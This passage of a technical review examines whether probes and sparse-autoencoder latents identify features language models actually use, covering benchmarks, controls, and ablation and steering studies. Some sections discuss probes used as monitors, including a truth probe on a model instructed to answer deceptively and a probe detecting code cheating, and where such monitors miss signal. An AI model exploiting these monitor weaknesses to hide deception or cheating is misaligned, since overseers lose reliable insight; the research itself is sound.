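| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

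With 50 latents, the TPP scores of two SAEs would have to differ by almost as much as the average score for a single run of each to tell them apart. Chanin also computed SCR and TPP at intervals during training. With 500 latents, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better.

Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of SynthSAEBench and measured how closely their latents matched the planted features. Sparse probing scores with 16 latents had a correlation of 0.82 with this match on tasks that mixed features the SAE could capture with features it could not. TPP scores with the usual 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. The correlation for SCR was 0.65 with 10 latents and −0.64 with 500, and even with 10 latents SCR ranked a perfect SAE built from the planted features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP also fails the untrained-network control, since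 Karvonen and colleagues found higher scores for SAEs trained on a random model than for SAEs trained on a trained model, though they warn that the random model's probes start from lower accuracy.

Chanin recommends avoiding both SCR and TPP, though SCR is still used, for example in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026). The most reliable score in the audit was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets with a cross-validated penalty, but even that had trouble separating SAEs of similar design. On the artificial data, sparse probing with 16 latents was above 99 percent accurate for almost every SAE when the target was a single planted feature, while the SAEs' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A few latents can therefore predict a label well together without closely matching the true features.

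## Experiments in which the right answer is known in advance

Controls can show that a list of features is wrong, but not what the correct list is. To find that out, researchers use cases where they already know the answer. They can generate data in which they choose which features predict the label, set a network's weights by hand, or study how a trained network handles a task whose variables they know, such as the names in a sentence. Generating the data is the most common method, but researchers then know only which features could solve the task, because which of them the network uses depends on training.

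### When two features predict the label equally well

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examined this gap in *What shapes feature representations?*, using images of single objects that each had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In some datasets, two of these properties always went together, so either was enough to get the label right. The researchers trained two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on these images and then used linear probes to read each property from the upper layers.

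One of the two properties was always much easier for a probe to decode. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. Probes on the untrained networks ranked the properties in the same order. In some layers of AlexNet, the harder property was even harder to decode after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly. A researcher who assumed that the network relied on both planted properties might therefore penalise an attribution method for correctly leaving one out.

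Probes could also decode properties unrelated to the label. After a network was trained to classify shape alone, for example, probes decoded colour and texture from it less accurately than from an untrained network, but still above chance.

In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen measured whether a network used a feature separately from whether the feature could be read from it. The inputs were 32 binary digits. An easy feature could be computed as a weighted sum of the first 16, while a hard feature required an XOR on the other 16 (XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true, which no weighted sum can express). The hard feature matched the label in 90 percent of examples, and they varied how often the easy feature matched it from 50 to 100 percent. To see which feature a network relied on, they tested it on data in which only one of the two features still predicted the label.

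When the easy feature matched the label 80 percent of the time, the networks already relied on it more than on the hard one. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly accurately even when it carried no information about the label, but they could decode the hard feature reliably only from networks that used it. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a network uses a feature if a weighted sum of the inputs can compute that feature, and better evidence if the network has to construct it.

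### Features that the task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen's easy feature was at least a candidate for solving the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, removed even that possibility. Their networks read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. From about 393,000 training pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, which left about 70,000. Tense can't help to tell these pairs apart, because it never changes. They did the same with singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison networks on equally many ordinary pairs. Finally, they trained probes to recover each property from both kinds of network, using new sentences in which it did vary. (The probes were small networks with 200 hidden units, not linear classifiers.)

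The table shows the probes' accuracy in percent for one type of network, which averages its internal states over the words of a sentence. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary pairs | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary pairs | Random word vectors, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
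| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding a property constant in training barely changed what the probes found, but starting from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones changed it a lot. Much of what the probes found therefore came from the pretrained vectors and not from the task. The automatic labels used to filter the data by tense agreed with an established benchmark's labels only 89 percent of the time, so some present-tense verbs probably remained in the "past" data.

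Ravichander and colleagues built a synthetic task in which the inputs were pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, and the label depended only on whether both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted a letter c at a random place in a random half of the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained a c well above chance, although the c was irrelevant to the label. When they varied the network from 10 to 600 hidden units, accuracy on the task stayed the same, but the probe did worse on the smaller networks. A larger network has more room for information it doesn't need, which is a reason to trust a positive probe result less as networks grow.

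Ravichander and colleagues did not change the networks' internal states, so their results show that a task does not require a property, which is slightly weaker than showing that the network ignores it. They suggest that a negative probe result can be more meaningful than a positive one.

### Features that become useful later

Whether a language model needs a feature also depends on which token one looks at. These models learn by predicting the next token, and Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call a feature useless at some point in a text if an optimal predictor of the next token could do without it. Transformers learn many such features, and Rofin and colleagues explain why by splitting the training signal for each activation into three parts:

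- **Direct learning** comes from the prediction of the next token.
- **Pre-caching** comes from predictions further on, because later tokens can draw on the activation through attention.
- **Circuit sharing** comes from all computations that bypass the activation. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that it learns in one place also appears in others.

Rofin and colleagues first tested this on a planted task. Each sequence began with random tokens and continued with whichever token had been most frequent among them. Probes could recover the most frequent token so far even during the random part, where it does not help predict the next token. They recovered it much less well when the researchers blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing during training.

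The board game Othello is a harder test. A transformer that has learned to predict legal moves from game transcripts also represents the state of the board, including squares that have no effect on the next move. Linear probes read these squares less accurately than squares that do affect it, and the gap widens in deeper layers. Rofin and colleagues retrained the model with the same seed and data order to add up how far each part of the training signal pushed it toward representing each kind of square. The table shows the 95 percent confidence intervals.

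| Part of the training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares that do not affect the next move, the effect of direct learning is indistinguishable from zero. The other two parts explain why the model represents these squares.

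This complicates any comparison between a probe and an attribution method. A probe may find a feature that gets a score of zero from a method that explains the next-token prediction. If the feature arose by pre-caching, the model uses it, but only for later tokens, so both results can be right. If it arose by circuit sharing, the model may never use it at that position. Retraining a large model to learn which happened takes too much compute, but Rofin and colleagues offer a check that takes less. They set an SAE latent to zero and divide the total change in the predictions for later tokens by the change in the prediction for the next one. In Gemma 2 2B, latents with very high or very low ratios were more often related to code and other formal text. The ratio describes only the finished model, so it can't show how a latent arose during training.

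### Equal roles, unequal strength

The studies so far concern features that a probe finds but the network may not need. A probe can also understate a feature's importance, because a network can represent a feature weakly and still depend on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary digits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, so the two features had the same role, each determining one output.

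To measure how strongly a layer represents a feature, they predicted the activations from the feature's value alone and computed the share of the variance that this explained:

R² = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h‖²

Here h is the activation with its average subtracted, ĥ is the prediction of h from the feature, and E is the average over inputs. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained more than 50 percent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5 percent. Even units that carried information about the hard feature mostly varied with the easy one.

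For a feature that is true half the time, the explained variance is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations with and without it. A tenfold difference in variance therefore means that the easy feature shifts the activations about 3.2 (√10) times as far as the hard one. As a result, an L1 penalty affects the hard feature more, as it does any unit with small values. Ranking features by strength would put the easy one far ahead, although the network needs both equally.

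An intervention confirmed that the network used its faint representation of the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues added or subtracted the difference between the average activations for a feature's two values. This could flip the network's answer about that feature on every input without affecting its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as expected from its smaller variance. When they kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's answers about the easy feature remained perfect, but its answers about the hard one fell to chance.

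Part of the gap arises because networks learn easy features first, and training on the hard feature beforehand narrowed the gap. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may have the same bias, since their training favors reconstructing whatever has the most variance. If so, the SAE latents that a probe can choose from may not include some features the network uses.

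### Feature dictionaries built from known variables

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built a reference from labelled variables, much as a probe does, and tested whether the model's behaviour depended on it. Their main example was GPT-2 Small, a language model that can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had traced this ability to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and had identified the variables that matter: the name to be predicted, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

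Makelov and colleagues approximated each head's activation as a sum:

a ≈ ā + u(predicted name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

The vector u for "the predicted name is Mary" is the average activation over the prompts in which that holds, minus ā, the average activation over all prompts. These vectors are differences of means, like Haufe and colleagues' patterns, and a linear probe could also find any information they contain. Makelov and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, the vectors for a variable are all zero exactly when the best linear probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

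They then ran three tests, each of which changed the model's activations:

1. Replace the activations with the sum above, and check that the model still favours the right name over the repeated one by about as much as before.
2. Remove the sum and keep only the average and whatever the sum failed to capture. This should do as much damage as replacing the activations with their average.
3. Edit one variable, for example by subtracting the vector for Mary and adding the one for Anna. The next token should be the same as when the researchers insert the activation from a real prompt that contains Anna.

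The dictionary passed all three tests. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, the prompts described a child who loves one of six animals and one of nine sports. After Makelov and colleagues edited the animal, the model ranked the new animal above the other five in 73 percent of cases, compared with 77.1 percent when they inserted an activation from a real prompt. Its accuracy on the sport, which they had not edited, fell from 85.5 percent to 82.8 percent.

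Makelov and colleagues also tested a plausible alternative, describing each GPT-2 prompt by its first, second and third names. Those three names contain exactly the same information as the original variables, but the resulting dictionary approximated the model's behaviour poorly. Showing which description matched the computation therefore required an intervention as well as good labels.

Makelov and colleagues used the dictionary to grade SAEs by changing a few latents in each SAE and comparing the effect with that of the real prompt. An SAE could therefore do well with a different but equally useful set of features, whereas it would have scored lower if its latents had to match the dictionary one by one. Two newer types of SAE, trained on the task's own prompts, came close to the dictionary. The standard type did worse, and worse still when trained on general text.

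One attention head showed how SAEs can miss faint features that a model uses. Removing the predicted name or the repeated name from the head's input changed the model's preference for the right answer by about the same amount. Yet SAEs found a reasonably accurate latent for up to 85 percent of the predicted names and for at most 10 percent of the repeated ones. The vectors for the predicted names were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated names. A probe restricted to the original latents would have had few accurate ones to choose from for the repeated names, even though the head uses them.

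To build such a dictionary, researchers need to know the relevant variables and the attention heads that carry them, and in this case both came from a long earlier analysis of one small model. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, still named the variables themselves but automated the search for where the model carries them. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one variable. For each connection between attention heads, they multiplied the change in the signal by the gradient to estimate how much the connection contributes to the change in the output. They kept the highest-scoring connections, checked them by ablation, and built the dictionaries there.

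On the name task in GPT-2 Small, the dictionary scored above 0.95 out of 1 on the first two tests, and more than 90 percent of the edits succeeded. Venhoff and colleagues also tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B on continuing a repeated pattern, where the scores were above 0.9 and more than 80 percent of the edits succeeded. The SAEs did much worse. In Gemma, 16 changes to the latents succeeded in only 40 to 50 percent of cases.

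These dictionaries are stronger references than a list of probe weights because their makers tested them by intervention, using activations from real prompts to show what a correct edit should do. However, they are not neutral references for every method. SAGE uses a gradient-based score to choose where to look, so it could favour gradient-based attribution methods, although the ablation check reduces that risk.

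### Planted answers for attribution methods

Researchers have also tested attribution methods against planted answers without using a probe. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a set of images with two blocks, one above the other. One block, chosen at random, contains a handwritten digit that determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. The gradient of the classifier's output should be large only in the digit's block, but in ordinary networks it was large in both. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also highlights the places where the digit appears in other images. They proved that it occurs in a simplified version of the task, for networks with one very wide hidden layer.

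In networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the images, the gradients highlighted only the digit. The method was the same as for the ordinary networks, so the difference lay in the networks. An ordinary network has to react to a digit in either block, and its output may really be sensitive to changes in the empty one. The planted answer marks where the information is, while a gradient measures what would change the output, so the two can differ even when the method is working correctly.

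*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023), the benchmark on which Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal, has the same ambiguity. Its images contain Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background, and the label depends on the shapes either linearly or non-linearly. When neighbouring pixels share noise, background pixels can become suppressors. Popular attribution methods often did no better than random scores or simple edge detectors, partly because they marked suppressor pixels as important. The benchmark counts this as an error even if the network uses those pixels.

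*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets the network's weights by hand as well as designing the data, so there is no need to assume that training produced the intended solution. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Emami and colleagues, 2025) does something similar on a larger scale, with pairs of models and datasets that each isolate one kind of behaviour, such as features that interact or cancel out.

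A very small hand-built network shows what such tests can reveal. Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

where both inputs are 0 or 1. The output is 1 if at least one input is on. With both on and a baseline of zero, the scores are:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation of one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 |
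| SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output has levelled off, so its slope is zero. Removing one input changes nothing because the other is enough. The remaining two methods split the credit equally. If the two inputs are always on or off together in the data, an L1 probe may list only one of them, which agrees with none of the methods. Every detail of this network is known, but the correct scores still depend on whether "important" means that an input is necessary or that it can produce the output on its own.

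### How far planted results carry over

Planted features are usually few, independent and either on or off, and the networks are small. Ravichander and colleagues studied recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors, not transformers. But if probes can find features that a small network does not need, a successful probe alone cannot prove that a large network uses a feature. Similarly, *AttributionLab* serves as a sanity check, because there is little reason to trust a method elsewhere if it fails on a network with known weights.

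Measured sizes and directions carry over to other settings much less well. In Lampinen and colleagues' image experiments, colour dominated the representations of plain convolutional networks, and shape dominated those of ResNets. But when the images contained three objects and the labels were binary, the ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. In small networks, dropout could reverse the advantage of easy features, depending on the optimiser. So the finding that a feature's strength can differ from its importance is robust, but it does not predict which features a particular large model will represent too weakly.

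Supervised dictionaries fall between planted tasks and ordinary use because they involve real models but templated prompts. Researchers still have to name the variables, and nobody has a complete list for open-ended text, so a dictionary can pass every test on the variables it includes and still miss one that nobody thought to label.

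## Intervention studies of whether the network uses what the probe picks

Nobody plants the features of an ordinary language model, so researchers test a probe's list by changing the listed features partway through the computation and watching the output:

1. Make the list on one set of examples.
2. Run the network on other examples up to the probed layer, and remove or shift the listed features there.
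3. Let the remaining layers run on the changed activation, and compare the output with that of an untouched run.
4. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen features, because almost any damage to an activation can hurt a network.

Removing a direction from an activation h and adding more of it, which researchers call steering, test different things. Suppose that the later layers compute the output r · h. Removing the part of h along a direction v of length 1 changes the output by −(v · h)(r · v), while adding a multiple av changes it by a(r · v). Removal therefore has an effect only if h contains some of v and the output is sensitive to v, whereas steering needs only the sensitivity. This means a researcher may be able to steer the network with v even if natural activations never contain it, in which case the network never uses it.

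People who deploy probes as monitors often confirm that the probe detects a behaviour and that pushing activations along its direction produces more of it. The main argument for a necessity check is that these results show only that the direction is sufficient to change the behaviour. Finding out whether the network needs the direction also requires removing it and measuring the effect on the behaviour.

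### Erasing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied the removal test to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the final activations, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), until no classifier beat guessing by more than one percentage point. Then they had BERT predict the words from the erased activations. Before the erasure, it predicted 94 percent of them correctly. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions.

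| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Words right after erasing it | Words right after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
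| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes found the start of a phrase far more often than the 59 percent expected from guessing, yet erasing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing the two phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions, so whether BERT uses phrase boundaries also depends on the task.

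The random control matters most for grammatical relations, in the first row. Elazar and colleagues count this property as important, but erasing it removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship, but the phrase boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses a property.

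### Ranking neurons by what they do

Elazar and colleagues erased whole properties. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested ranked lists of neurons and found two faults in the usual way of judging them (*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, 2021).

Researchers had typically judged a ranking of neurons by giving the top neurons to the same kind of probe that had ranked them and measuring its accuracy, which also depends on the quality of the probe. Antverg and Belinkov paired several rankings with two kinds of probe, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual BERT. In more than half of these combinations, one probe was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other probe was with its own best ranking.

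The other fault is that accuracy measures what information the neurons encode, which doesn't show whether the network uses it. To measure use, Antverg and Belinkov first set the top neurons to zero, but they could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 without changing the output. When the output did change, it mostly became a common word or stray punctuation. So they instead shifted the neurons by a multiple of the difference between their average activations for the two values of an attribute. An ideal shift in tense turns "sleeps" into "slept" and changes nothing else. For gender in Spanish, shifting 50 neurons in layer 2 produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37 percent of cases, while zeroing 50 neurons never did.

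The ranking that usually worked best for these shifts sorts neurons by the difference between their class means, much like the patterns of Haufe and colleagues, and doesn't use a probe. For Spanish gender, it reached 33 to 37 percent in the three layers tested, compared with 26 to 29 percent for a ranking by linear-probe weights. For English tense, the linear-probe ranking did slightly better, but it needed 50 to 60 neurons, while the mean-difference ranking needed 30.

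Part of this advantage comes from the test itself. The shift moves each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so picking the neurons with the largest differences also produces the largest possible shift for a given number of neurons. Comparing the rankings at the same total shift would be fairer. In another multilingual model, XLM-R, the probe's ranking did about as well as the mean difference. Both rankings changed the output far more than a random or reversed one did, so a linear probe's weights contain some information about which neurons the network uses.

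### Checking the edit before reading the result

When removing a property leaves the network's output unchanged, this is evidence against the network using the property, but only if the removal was complete. In the two-unit example from the theory of filters and patterns, projecting out the probe's direction left half of the concept in place. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe on the edited activations. If the new probe can still read the property, the network can too, and the unchanged output is little evidence about whether the network uses it. The paper deletes the whole subspace that INLP finds and compares the damage with that from deleting a random subspace of the same dimension. In every pretrained model it tested, probe accuracy peaked several layers after the layer where deletion did the most damage.

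INLP also removes too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that INLP makes random changes along with the intended one, and that mean projection and LEACE are more targeted. Removing the directions in which the class means differ is enough to hide a property from every linear probe. For the 41 grammatical relations in BERT, that is at most 40 directions, whereas INLP removed 738.

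Deleting the subspace a probe picks sometimes hurts a model more than deleting a random one. In *H-Probes* (2026), deleting a subspace that encodes hierarchical structure lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on school mathematics problems by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 points for a random subspace of equal rank. Results on the paper's other benchmark were mixed.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, turned both requirements into scores. Their task was to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". An edit should change what BERT represents about the number of the subject ("boy") but not about the number of the other noun ("keys"). Separately trained validation probes read both numbers before and after the edit:

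- **Completeness** is 1 minus the distance between the validation probe's output for the target and the intended output. For a swap from singular to plural, the intended output is "plural" with certainty. For a removal it is an even split.
- **Selectivity** is 1 minus the (rescaled) change in the validation probe's output for the other property. This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name.
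- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

The table shows four of the six methods at their best settings in BERT's last layer.

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear swap | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | non-linear swap | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
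| RLACE | linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the gap between them comes from swapping instead of removing. Canby and colleagues explain that swapping a noun's number produces the activation of a possible sentence ("boys" for "boy"), while removing it does not, because every noun in an English sentence has a number. The validation probes were not trained on activations without number, so removal's low completeness score may partly reflect the probes' errors. Still, producing activations of possible sentences is a good reason to prefer swaps. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time before AlterRep's swap and almost never after it. No method was reliable in every layer, and the non-linear swaps did best in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same scores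 to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M.

### A truth probe taken apart

Tiwari and colleagues tested a ranking of SAE latents by their alignment with a probe, the list most like those used as a reference. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether statements were true or false. The probe reads the last token of the prompt at layer 20 and separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

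They chose a probe with no penalty strength to set, because the latents that logistic regression ranked highest depended too much on that setting. The top 30 latents without a penalty had a Jaccard overlap of 0.62 with the top 30 under a weak penalty, 0.43 under a stronger one and 0.07 under the strongest, while training accuracy never fell below 98 percent.

Their ranking of latents by alignment with the probe, |w · dᵢ|, shares only 11 to 14 percent of its top entries with a ranking by gradient, which is how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with each latent. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.10. They then subtracted three equal-sized sets of latents from the activation: those near the top of both rankings (shared), those near the top of the probe's ranking only (probe-only), and random ones.

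With 16 latents, removing the shared set flipped the model's answer on 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for the probe-only set and 1 percent for the random set. Removing more shared latents raised the rate to 27 percent with 54 latents and to a peak of 31 percent with 96. It fell to 10 percent with 126, because the lowest-ranked shared latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a failure to give valid answers.

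| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of five seeds and data resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Ranked on one half of the statements, tested on the other | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The order was the same in all five resamples. In the held-out test, the shared set's lead shrank to 3.7 points. With 800 test statements, that is about 2.4 standard errors, so the lead is probably real. But the probe-only latents had more than two thirds of the effect of the shared ones.

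### How much of the result is built in

A latent needs a steep gradient to get into the shared set, and the probe-only set excludes latents with steep gradients. Since a gradient is an estimate of how much the output will change, the shared set should win even if alignment with the probe meant nothing. The way to check is to remove the latents with the steepest gradients, whatever their alignment. Tiwari and colleagues did report this, in a comparison of five sets of 16 latents:

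| Set of 16 latents | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask (alignment and activation) | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Latents with steep gradients did no better than latents aligned with the probe, so selecting by gradient doesn't explain the shared set's effect by itself. But the comparison is unfair to gradient-based selection, because removing a latent changes the output by roughly its activation times its gradient, and the ranking leaves out the activation. A latent that never fires on these statements can rank first, even though removing it does nothing. None of the five sets uses the obvious alternative, a ranking by gradient times activation, so we can't tell from this study whether a probe adds anything to a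 good attribution method.

The mask is better evidence for the probe, because Tiwari and colleagues fitted it without using the model's answers. It shares only 3 of its 16 latents with the list ranked by alignment, and it flips nearly three times as many answers. Projecting out the probe's whole direction flips 18.1 percent, so these 16 latents have almost the full effect. At least here, then, a probe can identify latents that the model uses if the ranking accounts for how strongly they fire. However, Tiwari and colleagues fitted the mask on all the activations and report no held-out test for it. The study also uses only one SAE, and a new training seed would change the available latents.

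Palit and colleagues ran a similar test in Llama-3.2-1B. They removed between 11 and 244 features that contributed to a probe's score but not to the model's answer. The probe's score changed by up to 2.87, but no answers flipped. The same caveat applies, since they had chosen these features because they didn't contribute to the answer.

In another model, Tiwari and colleagues also tested a probe that detects cheating in computer code. The probe's average reading was 3.84 on the original activations but only 1.00 on the SAE's reconstruction of them, so 74 percent of its signal was in the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. Removing the 50 latents that a mask ranked highest flipped 32.7 percent of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1 percent on the original activations. A list of latents for this probe would describe only about a quarter of what the probe reads. Comparing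 the two readings takes little work and should come before any ablation.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

The truth probe at least had a direction that mattered. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked whether the direction that reads a concept best is also the one that changes it best. They built a series of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

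where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ_W is the covariance within the classes. A small λ gives a direction tuned for detection, which cancels noise, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. They report λ in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. Since a harder push always changes more, they compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

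The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Detection was best near λ = τ, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, which fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ. In a sweep over ten layers, steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

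How much this matters depends on the concept. Steering with the best detector was only 21 to 64 percent as strong as steering with the mean difference for truthfulness, but worked about as well for sentiment. An intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27 to 56 percent for sentiment, but when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for detection and steering, that gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

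These experiments used directions computed from a formula, not trained probes, and they added directions without removing any. The result of 59 out of 60 therefore shows that the direction that best reads out a feature is rarely the one that best steers the network. This is a weaker finding than showing that the network ignores the information the first direction reads out, but it agrees with what the theory of filters and patterns predicts.

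A probe's training penalty plays the same role as λ. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that regression probes without a penalty decode their target but fail when used for interventions, even in a toy transformer where the researchers could train on every possible input. Probes with an L2 penalty pointed in almost the same direction as vectors fitted directly to the effects of interventions. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), removing the predictive but causally ineffective directions from probes improved median steering by 29 percent while reducing detection accuracy by only 3 percent. An unpenalised probe's weights are therefore the least reliable basis for a list of the features a network uses.

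Individual latents show the same split between what activates them and how they affect the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives latents in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score is how much amplifying the latent on a neutral prompt raises the probability of the 20 tokens. One latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Amplifying it made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by the right amount produced fluent sentences about hair.

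Latents rarely scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern reversed. Removing latents with low output scores raised the number of target words in the generated text from about 0.5 to more than 1.1, while removing latents at random made no significant difference. This measure counts the same tokens as the output score, so some of the gain is automatic. An independent benchmark, in which a language model graded the texts, gives better evidence. Its score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The claimed two- to threefold improvement is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's makers had published.

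A sparse probe selects latents by their input behaviour, meaning when they fire on labelled texts. In early layers, the latents it picks are therefore likely to detect a concept but have little direct effect on the next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the latents with the highest statistical scores were not the best for steering. But a latent with a low output score may still be used, because later layers may process what it detects before it affects the output. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers have low input and output scores, and ablation is the way to find out what these latents do.

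### When other parts of the network compensate

Ablation can also make a feature that matters look unimportant. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model during factual recall, another layer increased its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same tendency in individual attention heads on ordinary text, though the compensation was noisy and incomplete.

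Redundancy can also hide a feature's contribution. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) selected SAE latents in GPT-2 that each respond to one name, in a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. Removing one latent reduced the model's margin in favour of its name by 0.67 on average, compared with a typical margin of 3.71. With fifteen removed at once, the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts. A researcher who counted only changed answers would have concluded that the latents do almost nothing.

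Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer an explanation of the compensation. They used a True/False task, close to Tiwari and colleagues', in four models including Gemma-2-9B, with pairs of statements that differ only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues moved these core neurons gradually from their normal value (a dose λ of 1) through the midpoint of the pair (0) to the value they take on the partner statement (−1). Then they measured how much each later neuron or direction contributed to the answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

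E(λ) = own + γλ

Of the 81 later units that the core could reach, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These 52 units are counterweights that oppose the core in the intact model. They stop opposing it when its signal weakens, and nothing switches on after the damage.

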